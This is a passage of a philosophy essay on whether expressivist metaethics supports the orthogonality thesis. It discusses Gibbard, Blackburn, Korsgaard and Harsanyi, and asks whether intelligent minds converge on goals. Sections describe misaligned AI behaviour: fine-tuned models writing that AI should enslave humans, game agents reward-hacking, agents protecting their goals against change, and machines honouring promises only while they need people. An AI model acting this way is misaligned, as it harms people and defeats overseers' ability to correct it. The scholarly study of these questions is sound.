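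Even with both assumptions, the derivation concerns only logical entailment. It does not show that anyone could build a knowledgeable machine that accepts R, or that such machines are likely. Logic may permit minds that no practical method would produce. Armstrong argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, and argues separately that humans could build them. Gibbard's pairs help only with the first claim, and they remove only one objection to it, that knowing enough facts would logically rule out some goals.

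*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people confuse the modest claim that high intelligence could go with bad goals with the much bolder claim that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated. An expressivist who concluded from Gibbard's pairs that advanced machines will probably have alien goals would be making this mistake.

### Blackburn's tortoise

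Blackburn has a different argument, about how deliberation ends in action, modelled on Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). In the dialogue, a tortoise accepts two premises about a triangle: that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of the triangle are equal to the same thing. The tortoise does not yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise grants this as a third premise and still does not draw the conclusion. Achilles then needs a fourth premise, about the first three, and so on without end. Philosophers usually conclude that a reasoner needs a disposition to move from premises to conclusions, as well as the premises themselves.

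In "Practical Tortoise Raising" (*Mind*, 1995), Blackburn asks whether the same is true of the will. He argues that fact and reason together never settle what someone will do, and that deliberation always needs something else.

We can imagine a man sitting on a crowded bus whose friend points out that the woman standing next to him is about to faint. The man agrees but stays in his seat. The friend says that her condition is a reason to let her sit down, and then that people should do what they have most reason to do. The man agrees with both remarks and still doesn't get up. If he treats each remark as just another piece of information, no number of remarks will get him to stand. At some point one of them has to move him to act, and being moved is different from gaining another piece of information.

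For an expressivist, the "something else" is the attitude that a moral judgment expresses. Nothing the man's friend says motivates him, so an expressivist will suspect that he agrees only in words.

Yudkowsky's essay *Created Already in Motion* applies Carroll's lesson to machines. He imagines a mind which believes that pulling a toddler off the train tracks would be "fuzzle", a made-up word. The belief will not save the toddler unless the mind also has a mechanism that sends fuzzle acts to whatever controls its behaviour. Nobody can supply that mechanism by argument, because an argument affects only a mind that already has some way of responding to it.

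Blackburn is right that adding premises cannot be enough, but the comparison with Carroll also gives his opponents a reply. Drawing conclusions requires a disposition too, and hardly anyone infers from this that logic is a matter of taste. Someone who accepts the tortoise's premises and rejects the conclusion has made a mistake, even if no further premise would make him see it. A realist can say that the man on the bus is likewise making a mistake in not being moved. Blackburn needs a further argument to show that lacking the disposition to be moved is not a failure of reason.

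The realist's reply is a weaker objection to the orthogonality thesis than to Blackburn's view. A machine that could not draw simple conclusions would be bad at geometry, prediction and planning, so any machine that is intelligent in Bostrom's sense must have the dispositions that logic requires. It must also tend to take the means to its ends. But it is not clear why it would need to be moved by someone else's fainting. The man on the bus may predict exactly when the woman will fall and how badly she will be hurt. Even if he is mistaken not to be moved, the mistake need not make him worse at getting what he wants.

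### A coherent Caligula

Nothing so far has ruled out R. The LessWrong commenter made an exception for incoherent goals, and many philosophers have hoped that requiring coherence would exclude the worst goals.

Gibbard doubted this. In a 1999 discussion of the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, he imagined an "ideally coherent Caligula", named after the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty. This Caligula wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. Unlike the real emperor, who was probably confused and inconsistent, he has thought through everything this goal involves, and none of his beliefs or plans conflict.

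Whether such a person is possible depends on what coherence is. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023) proposes that a set of attitudes is coherent, roughly, if they could all fit the world together. A belief fits the world when it is true, and an intention fits when the person carries it out. On this account, a host who intends both to seat twelve guests at dinner and to invite only ten people is incoherent, because she cannot do both. Caligula and a machine that accepts R both pass this test. Caligula, for example, intends to torture his prisoners and believes that they will scream, and he could carry out that intention while that belief is true.

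A coherence test checks for conflicts between attitudes, so an agent that wants only one thing passes most easily. Most humans have much more trouble being coherent than Caligula does, because they want many things that can conflict, such as being honest and kind, seeing their children and finishing their work.

In *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, Millgram thinks that few ethical positions are coherent and well worked out, and that criticism from inside a set of values can overturn more of it than sceptics suppose. He mentions Nietzsche's example of someone so well trained in intellectual honesty that she begins to question the value of honesty. If a machine had a jumble of half-consistent goals, reflection might change them a great deal, but the need for coherence would not determine which ones to keep. A machine that wanted both to protect people and to turn them into paperclips could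 become coherent by giving up either goal.

A coherent Caligula creates a problem for some views close to expressivism. Sharon Street, a constructivist, holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from their own evaluative attitudes. If so, Caligula seems to have every reason to torture people. Expressivists do not have to agree. When Gibbard says that Caligula ought to stop, he expresses a plan for what to do in Caligula's position, with Caligula's desires. He plans not to torture anyone in that position, and he can hold this plan whatever Caligula plans.

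This difference arises because Gibbard explains what "ought" means, and on his account the speaker's attitudes matter and those of the person under discussion need not. Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, argues that Street still needs to explain what normative sentences mean. She and Gibbard disagree about what to say of Caligula, but they agree that he could exist, whatever account of meaning she gives.

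### Pain on Tuesdays

Street defended her view in a 2009 paper about Parfit's man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. Critics use such characters against anyone who thinks reasons depend on attitudes. They say the man is coherent but plainly has a reason to avoid agony on Tuesday. Street replied that once we imagine him in detail, he is much less clearly irrational than he first appears.

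Street's reply depends on whether he still minds pain when Tuesday comes. In Parfit's description, he does. On Monday he books an agonising operation for the next day to avoid a slight headache on Wednesday. At midnight he is horrified and tries to cancel it. Street compares this to a war between stages of the same person, in which the Monday stage plots against the Tuesday stage.

Danaher suspects that a skilled planner could not keep up this indifference, and there is some reason to agree. The man wastes effort fighting himself, and his Monday plans will fail unless he can stop his Tuesday self from undoing them. Bostrom argues that agents generally have an instrumental reason to prevent changes in their final goals, because they are more likely to achieve a goal if they still have it later. So if the man could alter his own mind on a Monday, he would have a reason to stop it from changing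 at midnight. He would then not care about pain on Tuesdays even while feeling it, so he would still not be normal.

Street also considers a man, Indy, who is already like that. Through an odd accident of evolution, Indy becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, much as a Buddhist monk might be while walking on hot coals. He feels the pain but is calm about it, so it no longer seems strange that he schedules his operations for that day.

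The philosopher Richard Chappell objects in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Indy does not suffer on Tuesdays, which is different from being indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. Chappell thinks we should instead imagine a man whose mind works the same way all week, and who cares about Tuesdays as such. If this man mistook a Tuesday for a Wednesday, pain would be as agonising for him as on any other day.

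Chappell then offers Indy a choice. A machine will either give him the complete experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday, or give him moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy picks the moderate suffering, he was never truly indifferent to Tuesdays. If he picks the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

Chappell is right that Indy is a different character from the one Parfit needed, but Chappell's own character is also coherent. This man chooses intense suffering on Tuesday knowing what it will feel like and when it will happen, and he gets what he prefers. Chappell's case against him rests on the intuition that his preference is irrational. Most people share that intuition, but it does not show that the man would predict anything wrongly or plan badly.

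Someone might say that the trouble with the man is that his goals are arbitrary. Scientists prefer simple theories to ones with unexplained exceptions, and perhaps rational agents should prefer simple goals. But scientists avoid needless exceptions because theories full of them tend to predict badly, and it is not clear what the corresponding reason would be for goals. Even if there were one, a ban on arbitrary exceptions would do little to rule out the paperclip maker's goal, which is much simpler than most people's.

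### Realist and Kantian replies

Realists such as Parfit conclude that there is more to rationality than coherence. Parfit thought that what agony is like gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it, on any day of the week and whatever else they want. A realist can add that other people's agony gives Caligula a reason not to cause it, so although his attitudes are perfectly coherent, he fails to respond to reasons he really has.

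Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if there are objective moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them. An agent might lack some faculty that full rationality or full understanding requires, and still be extremely good at choosing means to its ends. A realist who wants to refute the thesis must therefore show that any agent that good at planning would also have this faculty, and the intuition that Caligula is irrational does not show this.

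Some realists would not try. *Alienation and meta-ethics*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether you could understand everything about the world and the consequences of your actions and still find no appeal in what you should do. Realists must say that you could if they think that reasons do not depend on desires and that people can recognise a reason without being moved by it. They can firmly condemn Caligula while expecting the truth not to move him.

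Korsgaard's reply is more ambitious, because she argues that someone like Caligula is incoherent after all. In her view, a creature that can reflect on its desires needs reasons to decide whether to act on them. Its reasons come from ways it values itself, for example as a parent or as a citizen. These matter to it only because it is the kind of creature that needs reasons to act, so in valuing anything it must value being that kind of creature, which Korsgaard calls valuing one's own humanity. She adds that reasons are essentially public, so a person who finds reasons in her own humanity must also find them in the humanity of others. On her account, Caligula therefore cannot consistently treat his own purposes as important and his victims' purposes as worthless.

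Gibbard doubts that consistency requires so much, and the argument does seem weak at the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone else's. Caligula can admit that his victims' purposes matter to them, and even that they have good reason to resist him, without giving their purposes any weight in his own decisions. Similarly, a chess player can consistently admit that her opponent has good reason to attack her king while doing her best to prevent it. Korsgaard would say that this misunderstands what reasons are, but Caligula can reject her account of reasons and still accept every ordinary principle of logic.

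If Korsgaard were right, R might be inconsistent when fully spelled out, and Gibbard's derivation would fail for that case. But the orthogonality thesis could survive. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the inconsistency exists, and an inconsistency that hard to find seems unlikely to make Caligula noticeably worse at running an empire. Her argument is also about agents that step back from their desires and ask for reasons. David Enoch has objected to arguments of this kind that someone could be content to be a "shmagent", something very like an agent but without the feature that is supposed to bring morality with it. A machine that never asked whether its goal was worth having might not be an agent in Korsgaard's sense, but it could still be very effective at making paperclips.

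### Calling the paperclip maker irrational

Expressivists can also call Caligula and the paperclip maker irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most non-cognitivists now apply their account to normative judgments in general, including judgments of rationality. On Gibbard's 1990 account, someone who calls the paperclip maker irrational expresses their acceptance of norms that forbid what it does.

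She is not predicting that it will make mistakes. She could add, without contradicting herself, that it will outwit everyone who tries to stop it. Similarly, someone may think a grandmaster is crazy to give his life to chess and still not expect to beat him.

This affects how we should define intelligence. If we defined it as full rationality, so that no agent could be highly intelligent unless its goals were rational, then the orthogonality thesis would be partly a normative claim, if Gibbard is right. The woman who thinks it irrational to kill for paperclips would have to say that no highly intelligent agent could have that goal. Someone who accepted R would say that one could. They might agree about everything that any machine could do and still disagree about whether the thesis was true. The thesis would then be useless to anyone who wanted to know whether clever machines could be dangerous.

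Bostrom avoids this by stating his thesis in terms of intelligence rather than rationality. He notes that some philosophers use "rationality" to mean something "normatively thicker", and says he wants to know what different systems would do.

However, his own definition may not be entirely free of norms. He defines intelligence as instrumental rationality, which Gibbard's theory also covers. People who agree about all the facts can disagree about risk, just as they can about the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose one machine accepts a guaranteed hundred paperclips, and another prefers an even chance of 250 or nothing. The gamble yields 125 on average, but a cautious person may still think the first machine made the better choice. On Gibbard's view, saying which machine reasoned better expresses a norm about risk, though not a moral one.

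The solution is to measure what a system can do rather than how well it reasons. We can count how often its predictions come true, and how reliably it can bring about various outcomes in various surroundings when it is motivated to. The motivation condition is necessary because a machine that cares only about paperclips may lose at chess because it isn't trying to win. People's norms may influence which predictions and outcomes they choose to count, but once they have chosen, a system's score is a matter of fact. The orthogonality thesis is then the claim that a very high score could go with more or less any final goal, and people can investigate that without first agreeing on whether the goal is rational.

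## Would minds that accept norms tend to converge on the same goals?

The orthogonality thesis is that highly intelligent agents could have almost any goal, which does not imply that every goal is equally likely. An expressivist can therefore accept the thesis and still expect intelligent agents to end up wanting much the same things. This expectation gets some support from Gibbard, who thinks the capacity to accept norms evolved partly because it helped people get along.

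### Why people come to share norms

Gibbard argues that natural selection shapes what animals want and feel as well as what they notice, since knowing where a lion is helps an animal survive only if it also tends to run away. He speculates that humans, who depend heavily on each other, evolved two unusual traits: strong feelings about how people treat each other, such as resentment and guilt, and the ability to change these feelings by talking. Someone who resents a fair division of food and can't be talked out of it may start quarrels that leave him with fewer surviving children.

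Much of *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* concerns this kind of talk. *On the Importance of Conversation* (Morris, 2010) calls humans a species "addicted to conversation". Gibbard opens his book with the anthropologist Lorna Marshall's description of people talking day and night in a !Kung village in southern Africa. *Expressivism and Objectivity* (Railton, 2022) gives examples of what the villagers have to settle, such as how to divide a hunting party's catch and what to do about a neighbour who has become violent. They may agree on all the facts and still not know what to do.

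According to Gibbard, such discussion works because people tend to accept norms they hear others avow and feel pressure to make their avowals consistent. A group that talks enough will usually come to share many norms, and its members can then predict what will make each other angry.

This explains agreement within a group better than agreement between groups. Drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, but it hardly matters which, and the British and the French have settled on different sides. Some norms about sharing food or punishing theft may work the same way. People can also share norms without sharing final goals. A buyer and a seller may agree that nobody should break a contract, though the seller wants a high price and the buyer a low one.

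Schroeder (2022), in *Convergence in Plan*, contrasts "high-octane" explanations of agreement with "low-octane" ones. A high-octane explanation shows that anyone who understands a claim and reasons consistently is committed to accepting it, or at least to not denying it. Agreement about logic is the obvious example. A low-octane explanation appeals to causes such as evolution and culture. For example, for most of history, people thought they owed less to distant strangers than to their neighbours. Schroeder suggests that natural selection favoured this attitude because helping neighbours was advantageous in small groups of hunter-gatherers and helping distant strangers was not. This may explain why people held the view, without giving anyone a reason to hold it. Gibbard's story about coordination is also low-octane, so we should expect its effects only in agents whose history or circumstances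 resemble ours.

Some artificial systems may be in similar circumstances. Machines that share a port or a power grid need rules about which goes first, and if none can force the others to comply, they have to agree on those rules. Language models can discuss such rules and have learned from an enormous amount of human discussion. But the pressure on humans to agree comes largely from needs that a machine may not have. A person who quarrels with everyone risks losing food, protection and the chance of a family, and a few neighbours together can overpower them. A machine that can get what it wants without help, or can overpower anyone who objects, loses little by rejecting other people's norms.

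Even a machine that needed help might follow norms only out of self-interest. Rosati (2022) points out in *Gibbard on Reconciling Our Aims* that someone can get over his resentment by thinking that it is unfair or that people will consider him a jerk. She argues that Gibbard's evolutionary story does not explain why people would rely on thoughts about fairness rather than reputation. This difference matters more for machines than for people, because a machine that restrained itself only to protect its reputation would have no reason to continue once its reputation stopped being useful.

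### Gibbard's argument for a common goal

Gibbard makes a more ambitious case for agreement in his 2006 Tanner Lectures, which he revised and published as *Reconciling Our Aims* (2008). He argues that people who want to live together on terms that nobody could reasonably reject should all pursue a single common goal.

Gibbard begins with an example from Diane Jeske and Richard Fumerton. Two canoes full of children have capsized, and a man on the riverbank can save either his daughter, who is farther away, or two strangers' children, who are nearer. Many people think he is permitted to save his daughter. Gibbard then imagines two fathers discussing such a case in advance, when each is equally likely to be the one on the bank. Whichever father is on the bank will have one child in the far canoe, and the other will have two in the near one.

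If they agree that each will save his own, the absent father loses both children and the father on the bank loses none. If they agree to save as many children as possible, the father on the bank loses one child and the absent father loses none. On average, a father loses one child under the first rule and half a child under the second. So both fathers would choose the second rule, provided they could trust each other to follow it.

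In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi proved two theorems that generalise this reasoning. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls them the "impartial-observer theorem" and the "social-aggregation theorem". Both assume that a coherent person chooses as if she were maximising expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

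For the impartial-observer theorem, imagine choosing between societies with an equal chance of being anyone in them. If there are n people, and uᵢ is how good it would be for you to be person i, the expected value of a society is (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n. Since n is fixed, the society with the highest expected value also has the highest total. Gibbard gives an example with two people, Ida and Jay:

| | Society A | Society B |
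|---|---|---|
| Value of being Ida | 9 | 5 |
| Value of being Jay | 1 | 3 |
| Expected value | 5 | 4 |

Jay does badly in A. But if he complains, Ida can reply that he would have chosen A himself before he knew who he was going to be.

The social-aggregation theorem does not need this imaginary ignorance. It assumes that each person's good can be measured on a coherent scale, that societies can be ranked ethically in a coherent way, and that the ranking always favours whatever gives everyone better prospects. Harsanyi proved that the ranking must then follow a weighted sum of each person's good, a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ. If everyone counts equally, the weights are equal and the result is utilitarianism.

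Gibbard himself applies similar mathematics to people's goals rather than their welfare. A person's goals include everything she is trying to achieve, for others as well as for herself. He argues that people with different goals can end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each pursues her own goals and everyone achieves less than they could have.

Suppose one machine wants only paperclips, another wants only staples, and they share 100 tonnes of steel. Each can use 20 tonnes to make weapons. If neither does, each has 50 tonnes left for its own product. If both do, each has 30. If only one arms itself, it gets 70 and the other gets 10. Whatever the other machine does, each gets more steel by arming, so both arm and get 30. If both machines had valued paperclips and staples equally, neither would have wasted steel on weapons, and each would have had 50.

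Gibbard concludes that rules that let people pursue different goals are self-defeating, so anyone could reasonably reject them. He presents this as a challenge to other moral theories and does not claim that they cannot meet it. He assumes that everyone will keep the agreement and knows that the others will. This is a demanding assumption, since a father who can see his daughter drowning might break the agreement to save her. He also assumes that the rules of decision theory are requirements of coherence, which experts dispute.

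As the steel example shows, the mathematics does little to determine what the common goal will be. The two machines would agree to value paperclips and staples. Their agreement would not protect people unless people were parties to it or one of the machines already cared about them.

Even people who want fair terms may not agree on a goal. Suppose that four of the nine units Ida gets in society A come from having a big funeral, which matters to her but not to Jay. When Jay imagines being Ida in A, he values that life at 5 instead of 9. He then calculates the expected value of A as only 3, so he would choose B, while Ida would still choose A. Gibbard considers several ways to resolve such disagreements but admits that he has found no compelling answer.

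The argument's starting point is the main obstacle to applying it to machines. Gibbard says that he plans to live with others, if he can, on a basis that nobody could reasonably reject, and that he is addressing people who share this plan. He calls the plan an intuition and says nothing in his metaethics dictates it. A paperclip-making machine could lack the plan without being wrong about any fact. If we told it that it would have chosen different rules before it knew who it was going to be, it could reply that it already knows who it is. It might bargain with people while it needed their steel, but it would have no reason to keep its promises once it could take it.

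Rosati suspects Gibbard's argument will persuade only people already inclined to accept utilitarianism. That may be too pessimistic, since someone could care about fair terms without yet having a view about utilitarianism. But the argument gives no reason to care about fair terms.

### Do intelligence and good values develop together?

Good values might also be a by-product of learning. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung discusses Railton's 2020 suggestion that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to what matters ethically may depend on each other. Railton drew on evidence about humans, including the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If the connection is deep enough, any system with high general intelligence might be sensitive to ethical considerations, and engineers could not easily remove this sensitivity without damaging the system's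 other abilities.

Railton's hypothesis is compatible with the orthogonality thesis because it would make a wicked superintelligence unlikely, not impossible. Dung replies that the hypothesis is about moral reasoning, whereas the thesis is about goals. A system might write excellent papers on ethics without wanting to do what they recommend.

This reply is good but incomplete, because Railton writes about being "responsive" to ethical considerations, which may mean more than recognising them. If he means that intelligent systems will tend to care about them, he is making an empirical claim about goals. Evidence about psychopaths gives limited support to that claim, because recognising ethical considerations and caring about them might be connected in human brains for reasons that do not apply to machines.

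Francis Heylighen gives a different argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, based on what an agent has to ignore. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Life outside chess has even more possibilities, so no agent can work out the consequences of everything it might do. Animals cope because their evolved reactions direct them to what matters. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous.

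Heylighen thinks that an agent devoted to a single goal would lack this guidance and get lost among the possibilities. Language models avoid the problem because they have learned from human writing which continuations of a text are plausible, and have absorbed human values in the process. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. He says that a language model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would never propose human flesh as a raw material.

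He is right that an agent needs some way to ignore most possibilities, but it need not involve humane values. Chess programs aim only to win, and they beat the best human players because they are good at finding the moves worth examining. The world outside chess is much harder to search, and learning from human writing may be the most practical way to build a system that can deal with it. That would be a reason to expect such systems to start with something like human values, but whether they keep them depends on how engineers train them afterwards.

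This later training often includes reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens those that score well. A rule called the reward function assigns the scores. Dung argues that engineers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function, however pointless. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points forever by moving in circles instead of playing the game as its designers intended. They became very good at this, but their improvement did not lead them to a more worthwhile goal.

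This is good evidence that skill and goals can vary independently in games. Dung acknowledges that it may not extend to general intelligence. A system learns little if rewards are too rare, and nobody knows whether a wide variety of reward functions could teach it to solve complex problems in the real world. He also assumes that the reward function determines the trained system's goal, which is harder to claim for systems that learn in other ways.

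If general intelligence required certain kinds of reward, that would limit the goals intelligent systems could have, but the limit might have nothing to do with morality. A system rewarded only for making paperclips might learn too little about the world to become generally intelligent. It could learn much more if it were rewarded for making money in many different businesses, without learning to care about anyone.

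### Experiments on language models

Researchers can test some of this by retraining a language model and seeing how its conduct changes. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant provides code with security flaws, without mentioning them. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of these questions, it gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original model never did.

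The researchers also trained another copy of GPT-4o on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user had a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class on computer security. This copy did not become malicious. Both copies learned to write insecure code, so that skill alone cannot explain the difference, and the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered.

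In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues produced the same effect by retraining models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and more than 99% of their answers were coherent. The change is also easy to undo. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues restored good conduct by training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples.

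These results suggest that a model's values are connected, since training in one kind of bad conduct produced several others. This may be because the models learned from human writing, in which people who secretly sabotage someone's code are often malicious in other ways.

The results give much less support to the idea that intelligence protects good values. Training on a few thousand examples changed the models' behavior a great deal but left their answers coherent. Heylighen may be right about what a language model will propose after its usual training, but someone can easily retrain it. However, coherent answers are weak evidence of intelligence, and the retrained models behaved badly only some of the time, so the experiments do not show that a highly capable agent could steadily pursue a bad goal over months or years.

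### One end point, several, or nearly all

To compare these arguments, we can imagine a map of all possible final goals, with an arrow from each goal to the one an agent would adopt next as it became more intelligent. If the agent would keep a goal, we can call that goal a convergence point. Expressivism is compatible with any such map.

If there were only one convergence point, all sufficiently intelligent agents would tend towards the same goal. This would refute the orthogonality thesis if no possible design could resist this convergence. If some designs could, the thesis would still be true, but the agents it describes might be very rare. Neither Gibbard's arguments nor the experiments give much reason to expect a single convergence point. Gibbard's common goal is shared only by those who agree to it, and another group could agree to a different one.

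If there are several convergence points, an agent's final goal would depend on where it started. Coordination could produce several, since each group would settle on its own norms. The retraining experiments also fit this to some extent, because the models' conduct changed in many ways at once, as if they were moving from one overall pattern to another. If goals work this way, designers may not have to specify good goals perfectly, but only closely enough that the system moves towards good goals rather than bad ones.

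The remaining possibility is that nearly every goal is a convergence point, so agents mostly keep the goals they have. Bostrom's point that agents generally have a reason to protect their final goals supports this. In Häggström's example, a paperclip maker considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems but decides against it, because the switch would usually lead to fewer paperclips.

Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine that wanted to preserve ecosystems might offer to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip maker adopted its goal, and threaten otherwise to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it could find. The paperclip maker would then get more paperclips by changing its goal. Bargains like this could make goals converge, but on whatever the most powerful agents wanted, whether or not it was good.

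People seem to change their final goals after reflection. Dung suggests that a machine's final goal may be more like a basic human drive, such as the drive to eat or breathe, which people do not revise. That may be true of an agent with one clear goal and some control over how it changes. It is less plausible for a language model in training, which may have no single goal and whose values engineers can alter from outside. An agent's goals may therefore be easy to change during training but much harder once it can resist.

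## How can an expressivist speak of moral truth and moral knowledge?

Early non-cognitivists mostly denied that anyone could speak of moral truth or moral knowledge. Ayer thought that moral sentences state nothing true or false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logical positivist Rudolf Carnap took "killing is evil" to mean "do not kill", and concluded that there could be no moral knowledge or moral error. Yet most people say that it is true that slavery was wrong, that its defenders were mistaken, and that we now know better.

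Blackburn thinks that talk of moral truth and moral knowledge is legitimate, and that philosophers who cannot make sense of it should suspect their own theories first. Quasi-realism is his attempt to "earn" such talk from attitudes alone, and Gibbard later adopted the label too. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, points out that quasi-realists have to show that an expressivist can say "there are moral truths" sincerely, without contradicting or deceiving herself. To show this, they rely mainly on two moves.

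### Wrong whatever we think of it

One strategy is to read some claims that sound metaethical as moral claims. "Killing children for fun would be wrong even if we approved of it" sounds like a statement about where moral facts come from. Lenman (2014) explains in *Gibbardian Humility* that people can disapprove of what happens in imaginary situations, including ones in which their own attitudes are different. On this quasi-realist reading, someone who says that the killing would be wrong even if she approved of it is expressing her current disapproval of such killings, including those in situations where she approves of them.

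Suppose someone offers the woman who sees some boys tormenting a cat a pill that would make her find it funny. If the act were wrong only because she disapproved of it, she could stop it from being wrong by taking the pill. But she will say that the act would still be wrong, because the cat would suffer just as much. A dislike of liver is different, because if a pill made her enjoy liver, she would see no objection to eating it.

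The same reading explains why expressivists need not say that acts are wrong because people disapprove of them. In *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, Streumer (2025) gives the example of lying. A quasi-realist will say that lying is wrong because, for instance, it undermines trust, and will deny that her own disapproval helps make it wrong.

Lenman describes Sharon Street's objection that this success is dangerous. Evolution has strongly influenced which moral judgments people tend to make. If moral truths do not depend on our minds, either evolution tended to lead us towards them or it did not. Street thinks the first option is scientifically indefensible and the second leaves us no reason to trust our moral judgments. She originally aimed this argument at realists, but she thinks it applies to anyone who speaks of mind-independent moral truths.

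Gibbard replied in 2011 by distinguishing two kinds of realism that an expressivist might imitate. "Vast" realists treat moral judgments as indicators of separate facts, much as a thermometer reading indicates the temperature, so they must explain why those judgments are reliable. "Tempered" realists have standards for when to trust a moral judgment but do not treat it fully as an indicator of anything separate. Gibbard wants to imitate only the tempered kind. This seems the right reply for an expressivist, but it means he is not trying to recover everything realists say.

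### Minimalism about truth

An expressivist can also adopt minimalism about truth. If you tell me that it is raining and I answer "that's true", I have said only that it is raining. Minimalists think there is nothing more to truth than this. So if "lying is wrong" expresses disapproval of lying, "it is true that lying is wrong" expresses the same disapproval.

Quasi-realists explain "fact" and "property" in the same way. Saying that it is a fact that lying is wrong, or that lying has the property of being wrong, also expresses disapproval of lying. Streumer states the rules that quasi-realists use: a sentence expresses a belief if and only if it can be true, and a thing has a property if and only if a true sentence can ascribe that property to it. By these rules moral judgments are beliefs, which expressivists originally denied. If no sentence is ever true in a fuller sense, it is hard to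 say how quasi-realists still differ from realists, a difficulty that philosophers call creeping minimalism.

Falsehood is harder for quasi-realists to explain than truth. To call "lying is wrong" false is to judge that lying is not wrong, so they still have to solve the negation problem.

Minimalism also lets anyone call their moral judgments true. Gibbard's coherent Caligula, who wants only to make others suffer, can say "it is true that torture is right" and thereby express his approval of torture. Minimalism explains what people do when they call a moral judgment true, but they have to think about morality to find out which judgments are true.

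### Mistakes, disagreements and independence

Streumer considers three claims that most people accept but a simple relativist has trouble with. If "wrong" meant "disapproved of by me", then Fred, who disapproves of lying, and Susan, who does not, could both be right about whether lying is wrong, and each could be mistaken only by misjudging their own feelings. Quasi-realists can accept all three claims by treating them as expressions of attitudes. The table gives the attitudes Streumer suggests.

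| Claim | Attitude it might express |
|---|---|
| We can be mistaken about whether something is wrong | Approval of being willing to revise our disapproval in response to new information |
| If one person thinks something wrong and another thinks it right, at least one of them is mistaken | Disapproval of one person approving and another disapproving of the same thing in response to the same facts |
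| If we had not thought this act wrong, it would still have been wrong | Disapproval of doing it in circumstances in which we do not disapprove of it |

Mark van Roojen has suggested that plain moral sentences can express these attitudes equally well. For example, we can express the first by saying that it is right to be open to changing what we disapprove of when we learn something new.

The third reading is convincing, for the reasons the pill example brings out. The other two fit less well. Someone might approve of open-mindedness because it makes people pleasant to talk to, and still be sure that none of us is ever mistaken. Someone else might welcome moral disagreement because it keeps people thinking, and still believe that whenever two people disagree, one of them is wrong. Streumer offers these attitudes only as examples, and notes that quasi-realists can choose others.

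Minimalism explains disagreement better. To think that Fred and Susan are both right, you would have to disapprove of lying, as Fred does, and also tolerate it, as Susan does. If those attitudes are incompatible, nobody can consistently call both judgments true. This applies even to someone undecided about lying, since any consistent view she could reach would lead her to reject at least one of the two judgments.

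The claim that we can be mistaken is the hardest of the three for quasi-realists, because it applies to a person's current attitudes.

### Crediting someone with moral knowledge

Knowledge requires more than true belief. A juror who decides by tossing a coin that the defendant is guilty does not know it, even if he is guilty. Minimalism lets quasi-realists speak of moral beliefs and of their truth, but they still have to explain what more people mean when they say that someone has moral knowledge.

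*Expressivism and Moral Epistemology* (Valencia Pacheco, 2023) sets out Gibbard's and Blackburn's accounts of moral knowledge. In *Thinking How to Live*, Gibbard holds that when we say someone knows something, we express a state such as a plan to rely on their judgment. If I say that my sister knows whether it would be wrong to move our father into a nursing home, I express a plan to go by what she decides. Such talk helps people keep track of whom to trust. In a 1996 essay, Blackburn holds that when we call a judgment knowledge, we take it to be beyond any plausible revision or improvement. If I say we know that slavery is wrong, I rule out that we might learn or notice something that would give us good reason to change our minds.

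Kappel (2010), in *Expressivism about Knowledge and the Value of Knowledge*, develops a similar account of knowledge in general. On this account, to say that a detective knows who stole a painting is to approve of her position in a particular way. It implies that she should stop looking for evidence and act without allowing for the possibility that she is wrong. Saying only that her belief is justified does not imply this, because she might still have good reason to check an alibi. Two people could agree that her method is right 85% of the time but disagree about whether she knows, and Kappel's account treats this as a disagreement about whether her position is good enough.

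On these accounts, people have moral knowledge only if they have the corresponding attitudes. Suppose Carla's boss says that Carla knows that lying is wrong. She can know this only if she believes it, and according to a quasi-realist, believing that lying is wrong consists in disapproving of lying. So if Carla does not disapprove of lying, she does not know that it is wrong, however much she has learned about lies and the harm they do. Her boss must disapprove of lying too, because he cannot sensibly say "Carla knows that lying is wrong, but it isn't". His claim commits him to accepting that lying is wrong, and accepting that consists in disapproving of lying.

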